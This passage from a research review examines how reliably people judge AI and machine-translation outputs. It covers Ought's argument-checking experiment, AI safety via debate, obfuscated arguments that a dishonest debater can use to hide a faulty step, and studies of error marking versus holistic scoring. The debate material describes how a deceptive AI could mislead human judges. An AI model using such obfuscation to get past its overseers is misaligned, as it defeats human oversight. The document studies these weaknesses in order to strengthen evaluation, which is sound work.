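The first four steps of this argument each go from quotations to a subclaim, and the fifth goes from the subclaims to the main claim. The fifth step is faulty, because a reviewer can be excited that a film is spreading without being excited about its politics. This reviewer was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges who saw this step overlooked the error.

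Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, so a single bad step was enough to reject it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought had to decide how to combine their estimates. The results depended heavily on that choice:

| How Ought combined the estimates | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Best setting, chosen after seeing the results | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
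| A more moderate setting | 16 or 17 of 25 | 12 of 24 |

The uncertainty in the second row arises because Ought's text counts nine accepted false claims, while its accuracy figures fit eight.

The best setting caught almost every false claim but also rejected more than half of the true ones. It failed a step if roughly the most sceptical judge gave that step less than a 23% chance of being true. Each argument received about 32 judgments on average, so one unusually sceptical person could cause it to be rejected.

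These figures are for whole arguments, but there is also some evidence about individual steps. Nine arguments for false claims contained a step that about a quarter of the argument's judges considered less than 25% likely to be true, compared with only one argument for a true claim. The judges could therefore identify some bad steps, but most of the arguments for false claims contained no step that stood out this clearly.

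Ought also tested a simpler version in which judges saw the main claim with quotations that directly supported or undermined it. With the best setting for each version, judges were correct on 65% of claims in the simpler version and 69% in the one with subclaims. Ought notes that its results don't show whether this difference is real. Evidence did help, though, since people who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims.

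Ought's analysis of the mistakes helps explain why splitting the task did not work better. With eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had overlooked missing evidence, as they did with the Chinese film. The opposing expert could not point out the gap because rebuttals had to be quotations, and a quotation cannot show what a review leaves out. Ought also thought individual steps were too complicated in eight of the nine cases.

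Quotations could also mislead without their context. One false claim, that the characters in a film were high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review. In Ought's general description of the problem, a claim might seem more than 60% likely given a quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole text.

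Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One review conveyed a positive opinion of a film through a long description of its heroine's troubles. Each sentence said little about the film's quality, and the meaning came from the passages together, as with the montage lies described earlier. Others failed because the experts had argued poorly or chosen ambiguous claims.

The experiment was small, and Ought called its method "brittle" because judges disagreed so much. Wei Dai commented on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could not find a later update.

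### Using a debate to find the step that matters

Ought's judges had to check every step, whereas in a debate an opponent can direct the judge to the faulty one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in short statements, after which a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

For example, suppose a bookkeeper gives a false total for 1,024 receipts. The judge asks for separate totals for the first and second halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must also be false. An opponent who has added up the receipts points to a false half, and the bookkeeper has to split it and give totals in the same way. After ten splits, only one receipt remains, and the judge compares it with the bookkeeper's figure. The judge can therefore show that the total is false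 by checking ten additions and one receipt.

Irving and colleagues estimate the potential reach of this approach using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge without debaters can settle problems in the class NP, where someone can provide a short proof of a correct answer. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. "Short" and "reasonable" here mean growing no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

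*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the judge's work further. It proves that if an efficient debate can settle a problem of size *n*, the judge needs to check at most on the order of log *n* steps. Doubling the size of the problem therefore adds only a fixed number of steps to this limit.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debate and factored cognition both reduce a difficult question to pieces that a person can manage. The guarantees for debate assume that the judge evaluates the final piece correctly, but the Moses illusion and Ought's experiment show that people can fail even at this.

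Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with a computer program as the judge. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by the debaters. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Well-chosen local evidence can therefore help a judge answer a question about a whole image, but the experiment didn't test whether human judges would do as well with arguments in words.

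### Arguments whose faulty step nobody can find

The bookkeeper's opponent can win because they can add up the receipts and see which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described obfuscated arguments, where the opponent has no such check. The conclusion is false and at least one of many steps must be wrong, but neither debater can tell which.

For example, suppose one debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, meaning that its only divisors are 1 and itself. The opponent knows this is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. The first debater then splits the possible divisors into 100 ranges and claims that no range contains a divisor of the number. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which, because searching the ranges would take far too long. The opponent could show the judge the quick test instead,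 but many other questions have no such shortcut.

The judge can't verify an argument by checking a few steps and finding them plausible, because small chances of error add up. If all *n* steps of an argument must be right, and each is independently right with probability *p*, the argument holds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
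| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

A 100-step argument probably contains an error if each step is 99% likely to be right, but is almost certainly sound if each step is 99.99% likely to be right. A judge looking at one step would have to tell these probabilities apart, but Ought's judges often disagreed widely about whether the same claim was even likely to be true.

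When a judge checks every step, false alarms also add up. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good steps. The judge would then accept a sound five-step argument 77% of the time (0.95⁵), a 20-step one 36% of the time, and a 100-step one less than 1% of the time. More judges per step would help if their mistakes were independent, but not if they all overlooked the same missing evidence.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. It doesn't guarantee that such a debate exists for every problem.

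Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each smaller claim a probability, so it doesn't have to identify the false one. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if tiny changes in these probabilities don't change its conclusion. The 100-step argument in the table isn't stable, because its conclusion depends on whether each step is 99% or 99.99% likely to be right.

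## Evidence from machine translation

Machine translation offers the most direct comparisons between marking errors and scoring the whole output, because researchers have had raters apply different methods to the same translations. Raters also have the original text, so finding an error mostly takes knowledge of the two languages. Much of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems and has people rate the results. Raters usually work through a text in segments of one or more sentences.

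### Scoring one sentence by three methods

In direct scoring, the rater reads a segment and gives it one number. WMT has long used a scale from 0 to 100. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, 2 means that significant parts of the meaning are missing, and 0 means nonsense.

In MQM, the rater marks up to five errors per segment and gives each one a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Major errors may mislead the reader, while minor ones are noticeable but harmless. The rater never chooses a score, because Freitag and colleagues calculate it from the marks:

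| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Segment too garbled for the rater to pick out separate errors | 25 |

A missing comma usually carries a penalty of 0.1, but omitting the comma in "Let's eat, grandma" carries a penalty of 5 because it changes the meaning. A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, averaged across raters, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and distinguishing between systems.

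In *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) dropped the error categories and brought back the rater's own score. Raters marked each error as major or minor, then scored the segment from 0 to 100. The word "MISSING" appeared after every translation, and raters marked it if the translation left something out. The raters' tutorial used a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside" and recommended a score of 80 for "The dog walked outside", 20 for "The dog stayed inside" and 5 for a translation that doesn't mention the dog.

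One example in the paper is the English sentence "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted." The German translation turned the collards into cabbages and the chard into lard. The table gives the paper's ESA score and plausible scores for the other two methods.

| Method | What the rater does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, 0 to 6 | Decides that significant parts of the meaning are missing | 2 |
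| MQM | Marks "cabbages" as a minor mistranslation and "lard" as a major one | Penalty of 1 + 5 = 6 |
| ESA | Marks both words, then scores the sentence | 17 out of 100 |

If an MQM rater considered both errors major, the penalty would be 10, so severity matters a great deal. The penalty also depends on length. It would double if the same sentence and translation appeared twice in one segment, although the translation would be no worse. Kocmi and colleagues give this as a reason for letting ESA raters choose the score. Even so, the weights that best reproduced ESA raters' scores from the errors they marked were 1 for a minor error and 4.8 for a major one, very close to MQM's.

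### Crowd workers and professionals on the same translations

Freitag and colleagues had people re-rate translations of news articles from the 2020 WMT competition, covering 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. They compared ten translations for each language pair, some by machines and some by people. Crowd workers and one group of professional translators scored the segments from 0 to 6, while a separate group of professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). All raters could see the surrounding document.

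| Translation | Crowd workers' score (rank) | Professionals' score (rank) | Professionals' MQM penalty (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, human B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| English–German, human A | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
| English–German, human P | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
| English–German, best machine | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
| Chinese–English, human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
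| Chinese–English, human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| Chinese–English, best machine | 5.11 (1) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |

By either method, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Among translations from Chinese, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one human translation seventh. They also ranked human translation P below two machine translations. Linguists had written P by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

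The crowd workers' scores were also much closer together. From the best to the worst English–German translation, their average fell by 0.46 points, while the professionals' fell by 1.84. The crowd workers gave the worst machine system 4.85, while the professionals gave it 3.32. Each segment had one crowd rating and three professional ratings, so the crowd scores are noisier, but noise alone would not make them so much higher.

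Only the two groups of professionals differ in format alone, and their rankings were almost the same. No crowd worker used MQM, so comparing crowd workers' scores with MQM ratings doesn't isolate the effect of marking errors. Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM separates human from machine translations more clearly, but a penalty from 0 to 25 naturally produces larger differences than a score from 0 to 6. A fairer measure is the gap between the lowest-ranked human translation and the best machine translation as a share of the gap between the best and worst translations overall. For Chinese–English this share is 58% by both methods. For English–German it is 27% by MQM and 20% by direct scoring, a modest advantage for MQM.

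The study is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of expertise than of format. Format may still matter for individual segments, where the professionals' scores and MQM penalties had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. But without a trusted answer, nobody can say which method was right when the two differed.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also found an effect of expertise while keeping the format fixed. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers without translation qualifications ranked translations from Chinese into English. The professionals clearly preferred the human translation to Microsoft's machine translation. The non-experts preferred it too, but the margin could have been due to chance. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.254 against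 0.130 on the 18 documents that all five people rated. Among the four who rated all 49 documents, the gap was smaller (0.265 against 0.196).

In one sentence from the study, the human translation misspelled Los Angeles as "Los Angles" and left out that a library was downtown. Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's machine translation, but two of the three non-experts ranked the two versions equal. Toral and colleagues see this as a sign that non-experts tolerate errors more readily, but a ranking can't show whether they missed these local errors or noticed them and didn't mind.

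### Planted errors that lower the score but go unmarked

Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with MQM on English–German translations by 12 machine systems and one human. Eight bilingual speakers did one round of ESA, and ten translators from another company did a second. Ten professionals experienced in MQM did the MQM annotation. All of these people could read both languages, so none were laypeople in the relevant sense.

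To check that the raters were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. In their illustration, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each rater saw the original and the damaged version at different points in the same batch.

| Result | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| The damaged version received a worse score | 86% | 78% |
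| The damaged version received more marks | 54% | 70% |
| The rater marked the planted words | 56% | 76% |

ESA raters marked the planted error only slightly more than half of the time, even though it is local and blatant and takes no special knowledge to spot. They changed their scores for the whole segment in response to it far more often. This is nearly the opposite of what the claim about non-experts predicts.

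The 86% and the 56% are not directly comparable, however. A rater who noticed nothing would still give the damaged version a lower score about half of the time by chance, but would rarely mark the planted words by chance. Suppose that raters who notice the error always lower the score, and that the rest do so half of the time. If *q* is the share who notice, then

*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = 0.86,

which gives *q* = 0.72. If raters who notice nothing often repeat the same score, *q* is higher, up to 0.86. On these assumptions, at least 72% noticed something wrong, so in at least 16% of cases the raters noticed the damage and left the planted words unmarked.

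The raters could hardly have missed "squirrels tense". Some probably felt that a low score was enough. Kocmi and colleagues accept this, noting that a missed mark matters less in ESA because the rater can still adjust the score. In MQM an unmarked error doesn't lower the score, so raters have a stronger reason to mark it. The MQM raters also had more practice and were paid twice as much per hour. Format, experience and pay could each explain why the MQM raters marked 76% of the planted errors.

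So marking errors is not necessarily the reliable part of a rating, even when the errors are simple. The experiment provides less evidence about holistic rating without marking, because ESA raters score a segment only after looking for errors in it. MQM scores are calculated directly from the marks, so the 78% isn't a separate judgement either. The researchers didn't include a group that only scored the segments, which would have provided this evidence.

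Other results suggest that ESA scores contain information that the marks leave out. Kocmi and colleagues treated an earlier set of MQM ratings from WMT 2023 as the best available standard. The raters' own ESA scores matched it better than scores calculated from their marks, with rank correlations of 0.227 versus 0.170 for the bilingual speakers. The difference was much smaller for the translators (0.250 versus 0.236). ESA and the new round of MQM each ordered 94.9% of system pairs as the standard did.

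If the WMT marks are correct, the raters missed most of the errors. The ESA marks overlapped with only 29% of the errors marked for WMT, and the new MQM marks with 32%, even though a single shared character counted as an overlap. Of the ESA marks, 93% had a counterpart in the WMT data, but this figure overstates their precision because it counts segments without any ESA marks as full matches.

ESA was also quicker. The median time per paragraph was 29 seconds, compared with 38 for MQM.

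Kocmi and colleagues also report better agreement for ESA, with a correlation between different raters' scores of 0.482, compared with 0.281 for MQM. But the ESA figure compares two rounds in the same interface, while the MQM figure compares the new round with the WMT round, which used different software and presented the translations in a different order. The WMT raters also marked 3.37 errors per segment, compared with 0.53 in the new round. These differences would lower agreement under any method, so the higher correlation is weak evidence that ESA is easier to agree on.

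A fairer test had the same people repeat their work two months later. Their first and second scores correlated at 0.403 under ESA and 0.189 under MQM, although a measure of rank correlation was higher for MQM (0.207 against 0.149). Repeated marks overlapped in only 29% of cases. The paper gives this figure for MQM in the text and for ESA in a caption, but it is low for either method.

### Isolated sentences and whole documents

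Whether raters score a translation or mark its errors, they can be shown a single sentence or the whole article. For years, most translation studies showed raters single sentences in random order, which made many global errors impossible to find.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) found that Microsoft's system had reached human parity, which it defined as no statistically significant difference between human and machine scores. The scores came from bilingual crowd workers who rated single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same translations with professional translators. The translators compared a human and a machine version and chose the better one, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole news articles. Four translators judged how well each version conveyed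 the meaning of the Chinese, and another four judged only the quality of the English, without seeing the Chinese.

| Judgement | Human better | Machine better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 19 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 22 |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 36 |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 57 |

When professionals compared single sentences for meaning, the machine translation's small lead could easily have been chance. When they compared whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. In one article, the human translator always called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. This inconsistency is a global error that a rater can only notice by seeing several of the sentences, although "Twitter" is wrong wherever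 it appears.

In this experiment, raters making holistic judgements detected a difference that raters making the same kind of judgement missed when they saw less text. This is evidence against the idea that people are generally poor at judging whole outputs. But these raters were experienced professionals comparing two versions. Someone rating a single translation might not notice that the app's name keeps changing.

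Agreement between raters was not noticeably lower on whole articles either. For meaning, Cohen's kappa was 0.13 on articles and 0.14 on sentences. For English, it was 0.32 on articles and 0.13 on sentences. Läubli and colleagues also included some translations whose words they had shuffled into nonsense. Raters preferred the intact version in 39 of 40 articles and 123 of 128 sentences, and called the rest ties. This was an easier test than the planted errors in ESA, because nearly the whole text was nonsense and raters saw a good version beside it.

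Translators agreed less often when they gave one score to a whole document than when they scored single sentences. In the first study described in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021), professional translators scored how well translations kept the meaning. In one set of texts, they gave the same score in 63% of cases for single sentences and 44% for documents. In the other set, the figures were 67% and 42%. One translator admitted being distracted, so Castilho added another to check the results, but the gap remained. The translators also found whole documents more tiring and said errors were harder to spot in them.

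A possible explanation is that translators who give a document a single score must each decide how much a bad sentence matters when the rest is good. When asked only whether a document contained an error, the translators in one set agreed every time, because every document contained one. Their answers therefore could not distinguish better documents from worse ones.

In a follow-up, eight translators scored each sentence separately, sometimes seeing isolated sentences in random order and sometimes with the full text available. The gap in agreement on meaning almost disappeared. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.321 for isolated sentences and 0.295 with the full text in one set, and 0.237 and 0.224 in the other. The translators also found problems easier to recognise when they could see the full text.

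Translators agreed less on whether a sentence contained any error when they could see the full text. Alpha fell from 0.288 to 0.224 in one set and from 0.269 to 0.151 in the other. The second drop is nearly half the original value, although Castilho calls the differences in that set quite small. Translators who can see the whole document may find additional errors that depend on context, and may not all find the same ones. The study had no trusted list of errors, so detection could have improved even though agreement fell.

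Freitag and colleagues' MQM raters worked in a similar way, marking one segment at a time with the document in view. They had explicit instructions to mark a translation as wrong if it didn't fit the rest of the document. Yet the two categories for inconsistency made up only 0.4% of the errors they marked in English–German and 1.1% in Chinese–English. Inconsistencies may have been rare, and raters may also have missed many or filed some under mistranslation. The MQM results are overwhelmingly about local errors and provide little evidence of how well marking works for global ones.

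### How far human marks overlap

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (October 2026) gives the clearest recent figures on error marking. It compares different human raters' marks on the same translations, using MQM data from WMT 2023 and ESA data from WMT 2025. The table gives the F1 scores for these comparisons.

| What had to match | MQM, WMT 2023 | ESA, WMT 2025 |
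|---|---|---|
| Any overlap, even one character | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Overlap, with both marks major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Overlap, with both marks minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Both marks for missing content | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Both raters found no errors in the segment | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The 0.51 is the highest figure in the table, and it uses the most generous rule. Under the same kind of rule, the two raters in MisSpans, who had the true story to compare against, reached 0.846. A translator has the original text, but often has to decide whether a phrase is wrong or merely clumsy. The lower figures for minor errors suggest that these decisions cause much of the disagreement. The average kappa in *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) is also about 0.51, but it measures agreement on whole sentences.

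In the MQM data, F1 between raters was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.36 for omissions. Missing content was no harder to agree on than wrong content, probably because raters could check the translation against the original text. Readers of a chatbot's answer usually have no such text. F1 was 0.08 for inconsistencies and 0.01 for inconsistent terminology. These low scores would fit with global errors being hard to find, but both categories were rare, which also lowers agreement and makes the estimates unreliable.

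Researchers use ESA widely despite the low overlap. The WMT 2025 data covers 14 language pairs and several kinds of text, including news, literature and social media. ESA suits a campaign of this size because it needs bilingual speakers or translators rather than scarcer MQM specialists, and because the raters' scores can rank systems even when their marks are incomplete. Other researchers have tried to improve the marks, for example by having raters mark two translations side by side or revise existing marks.

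The ESA scores from 2025 also varied widely between raters. For nearly all language pairs and kinds of text, alpha was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The main exception was translation into Egyptian Arabic, where alpha was above 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions told raters to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or variant. The raters did so consistently, while the language models in the study gave many of the same translations high scores. People can therefore agree almost perfectly on a score for a whole output when the fault is obvious to them and the instructions fix the penalty. In this case, however, raters could have seen the fault in any one sentence.

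## Marking errors in generated prose and scoring the whole

Unlike raters of translations, readers of an AI-written news story or medical answer often have no original to check it against. Several research teams have asked people to mark or flag errors in such text in English. Some also collected overall scores for the same text or compared the raters with experts, so their results bear directly on whether people find particular errors more reliably than they judge the whole.

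### What lay raters notice in a paragraph

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) gave language models the first sentence of a news article and had them write the next paragraph. Ten crowd workers read each paragraph without knowing whether a model or a person had written it. They marked the smallest stretch of text that contained each problem, chose one of ten types, rated the severity and explained what was wrong. The resulting dataset, SCARECROW, contains more than 41,000 marks on about 1,300 paragraphs.

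The workers first took one to two hours of paid training and had to score at least 90 out of 100 in a test. Dou and colleagues had also shaped the ten error types around what crowd workers noticed in trial rounds. Both steps favour the raters, and the second tilts the scheme towards problems that laypeople can see.

There was no trusted list of the errors, so Dou and colleagues compared each worker's marks, word by word, with the combined marks of the other nine. In the table, the hit rate is the share of words marked by the others that the worker also marked. The next column gives the share of the worker's marked words that at least one other worker also marked. For both measures, marks matched only if they gave the same error type.

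| Type of problem | Example | Hit rate | Confirmed by another worker | Confirmation expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Poor service "or service that is bad" | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Off-prompt | A text about dogs turns to visits to the dentist | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Needs Google | An unknown artist said to live in Pensacola | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Incoherent | A map of cheese toast drawn on toast | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
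| Bad maths | £1,000 converted to $18,868 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Technical jargon | "Photovoltaic" | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Self-contradiction | Staff on unpaid leave, but no cut in working hours | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Grammar and usage | Cats' "emoticons" instead of emotions | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Commonsense | A dress made at a spa | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

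The last column gives the calculated chance that at least one of the other nine workers confirms a mark. The calculation assumes that each worker finds each error of a given type with probability *p*, the hit rate, independently of the others, and never marks correct text. The chance is then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁹. For commonsense errors, *p* is 0.02, which gives 0.17, the same as the observed rate. The calculated and observed rates are also close in the other rows. A low confirmation rate may therefore mean only that nearly everyone else missed the error.

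It may also mean that the marks were arbitrary, because the formula works equally well for workers who pick at random from a fixed set of harmless phrases. Dou and colleagues concluded from their trial rounds that most of the marks were real problems, but the table's figures can't confirm this. Workers also marked errors in human-written paragraphs. The most common was Off-prompt, and Dou and colleagues suspect that many of those marks were false alarms.

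The order of the rows does not fit well with the claim about non-experts. Wrong facts and violations of common sense are usually within a single phrase, yet workers rarely marked the same ones. They agreed much more often on repetition and changes of subject, which readers can notice only by comparing a passage with the prompt or earlier text. Agreement on self-contradictions was between these two groups.

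These results warrant some caution. The paragraphs were only about 80 to 145 words long, so no two parts of one were far apart. Off-prompt passages tend to be long, which makes it easy for two marks to overlap. Workers could also label the same oddity differently. One reader might find a dress made at a spa incoherent, while another might find it contrary to common sense. The hit rate of 0.02 is measured against everything that any of nine other people found questionable, so it doesn't mean that people miss 98% of blatant errors.

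The agreement figures are much higher, but misleading. Dou and colleagues reported Krippendorff's alpha above 0.6 for every error type. The highest value, 0.99, was for arithmetic mistakes, but workers had left 99% of the words unmarked for that type. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, note that these values were not corrected for chance agreement. When they recalculated alpha with that correction, using three of the workers on each text, it averaged 0.14.

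SCARECROW contains little evidence about errors that take special knowledge to find. If workers didn't know whether a statement was true, they marked it "Needs Google", and they were instructed not to look it up. A worker reading the methotrexate answer would probably have put that label on both the dangerous dose of 15 mg a day and the correct statement about when the pain eases. The label is a useful warning to readers, but it doesn't show them which statement is wrong.

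### Turning global errors into marked passages

Goyal and colleagues used much longer texts, in which global errors can occur across many sentences. Language models had written these texts, which summarized novels and film scripts in about 35 to 40 sentences. In one summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, a Mr. Lorry explains something to Miss Manette, though nothing earlier identifies him. The scene then jumps to a courtroom where a Mr. Darnay, also unidentified, is on trial. Each sentence reads well, but the earlier ones leave out context that the later ones need.

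In their scheme, SNaC, a rater reads the summary two to four sentences at a time, with all earlier text still visible, and marks each problem where it appears. There are four types of coherence error: a character who isn't introduced, a reference to an event or object the reader hasn't heard of, an abrupt change of scene, and an inconsistency. For an inconsistency, the rater also marks the earlier passage it conflicts with. Three further types cover language errors such as bad grammar and repetition.

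Eleven crowd workers first did a trial task in which the researchers sent each worker feedback. They then marked 150 summaries, three workers to each. The researchers marked another ten themselves. The 160 summaries have about 9,600 marks in total.

Goyal and colleagues also had crowd workers score the coherence of 100 whole summaries from 1 to 5, which makes this close to a direct test of the claim. Both tasks involve global errors, but the form of the rating differs. If people do badly on global errors mainly because a single score is a poor way to report them, marking the errors should help. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each kind of judgement.

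| Judgement | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the whole summary, 1 to 5 | 0.19 | – |
| Does this group of sentences contain a coherence error? | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Does this sentence contain one? | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Words marked: character without introduction | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Words marked: abrupt change of scene | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Words marked: unexplained event or object | 0.10 | 0.25 |
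| Words marked: inconsistency | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Agreement rose from 0.19 to at least 0.59 when workers marked errors. Part of that increase must come from the simpler question, since the higher figures are for yes-or-no answers about a few sentences at a time. These workers had also received feedback on their mistakes. Goyal and colleagues make a fairer comparison with short news summaries, which are about as long as one of the groups of sentences in SNaC. Crowd workers had scored those summaries for coherence, and their alpha was 0.49 after the scores were converted to yes or no. SNaC's 0.69 is still higher, but it comes from different texts and differently trained workers.

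Most of the success comes from characters without an introduction, the most common type of error. To find one, a rater only has to notice a name and check whether it has come up before. Agreement on inconsistencies was much lower, with an alpha of 0.13 among crowd workers and 0.18 among the researchers. Small differences in where the marks began and ended explain some of this, but even after the researchers evened those out, the values were only 0.21 and 0.29. Inconsistencies were also rarer, which tends to lower alpha, but these results are no evidence that marking makes them easy to agree on.

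The workers seem to disagree mainly because they miss errors. In one summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Gabriel Oak's "reputation as a shepherd" makes it hard for him to find work, and the summary never explains why. Only one of the three workers marked this, but Goyal and colleagues count it as an error under their definition. They found that an individual worker's marks were mostly right even when nobody else had made them. Measured against the other two workers' combined marks, a worker found 71% of the characters without an introduction, 36% of the abrupt changes of scene and 17% of the unexplained events and objects.

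Goyal and colleagues therefore kept every mark that any of the three workers made. If each worker independently finds 17% of the errors of a given type, three workers together find 43% (1 − 0.83³) and still miss more than half.

### What the overall coherence scores followed

For the same summaries, Goyal and colleagues also correlated the number of errors each worker marked in a summary with the overall score that worker gave it. Summaries with more marked errors tended to get lower scores, but the correlations were weak (−0.34 for language errors and −0.26 for coherence errors). The scores were supposed to measure coherence, so language errors should have correlated less strongly with them than coherence errors did.

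Goyal and colleagues conclude that raters give grammar more weight than coherence, but with 100 summaries, a gap of 0.08 between two weak correlations could easily be chance. The direction of the gap is plausible and fits the earlier finding that crowd workers judge generated text more by its form than by its content. One coherence error, the unexplained event or object, had a correlation of −0.29, stronger than the correlations for repetition or unclear pronouns.

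The number of scene changes had almost no correlation with the overall score, although abrupt changes are one of the clearest differences between these summaries and those written by people. The workers had noticed the changes, since they marked them themselves, but apparently they either didn't count them against the summary or were no longer thinking about them when they chose a score. A developer therefore can't tell from a low coherence score whether the plot is incoherent or the prose is clumsy.

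In summaries by the smaller models, workers were more likely to leave a coherence error unmarked if the same passage was also ungrammatical.

### How many of the marks are right

Goyal and colleagues trusted most of their workers' marks, but a later check of another group was less favorable. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025, revised 2026), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues had crowd workers mark errors in short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from structured data. The workers could see the data. They had also passed an entry test in which only 50 of 230 candidates matched the researchers' own marks well enough.

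The researchers then examined 108 of the workers' marks.

| Verdict on the mark | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 45% |
| Partly correct | 4 | 4% |
| Real problem, wrong type | 17 | 16% |
| Incorrect | 31 | 29% |
| Impossible to decide | 7 | 6% |

Workers who had been selected and tested, and who had the data in front of them, therefore made fully correct marks less than half the time. They pointed to a real error 65% of the time (the first three rows combined).

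The sample probably makes the workers look worse than they were. Kasner and colleagues say they sampled the workers' marks by the same method as the language models' marks, for which they took equal numbers from each type of error. Rare and difficult types, such as misleading statements, would then count as much as plain contradictions of the data. The verdicts are also uncertain, because the researchers didn't have a second person check each one. On another set of 12 texts, the researchers' own marks overlapped with an average F1 of only 0.444.

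Much of the difference from SNaC is probably due to the kind of error being marked. Readers who mark a character as unexplained are reporting their own confusion, which is hard to be wrong about, whereas the data can prove a reader wrong for marking a temperature as false. High precision on the first kind of error therefore doesn't guarantee high precision on the second.

Kasner and colleagues mainly wanted to compare people with language models, so they had six models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mark the same texts. The researchers judged 49.5% of a sample of the models' marks correct, close to the workers' 45%. However, the models' sample also included a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini.

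The models' correct marks overlapped with the human marks by only 51%, even when the error types didn't have to match, so people had missed roughly half of the faulty text that the models correctly marked. In SNaC, a model that Goyal and colleagues trained on the pooled marks also found more of the common coherence errors than a single worker did, but it raised more false alarms.

Kasner and colleagues accept that marking spans doesn't suit omissions and recommend combining it with other methods.

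### Separate crowds for flags and for scores

A rater can also report which kinds of error a response contains without marking where they are. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers read a whole response and answered yes or no for each of ten kinds of error. The responses were news summaries, product descriptions and instructions for everyday tasks. To keep the list of errors from influencing the overall scores, a separate group of crowd workers rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked.

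Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate how far the scoring crowd's average score falls when each error is present. The score fell most when a response refused to answer. It fell much less for false statements and for statements that misrepresented the user's request. A response could therefore score well while containing the errors that would harm a user most.

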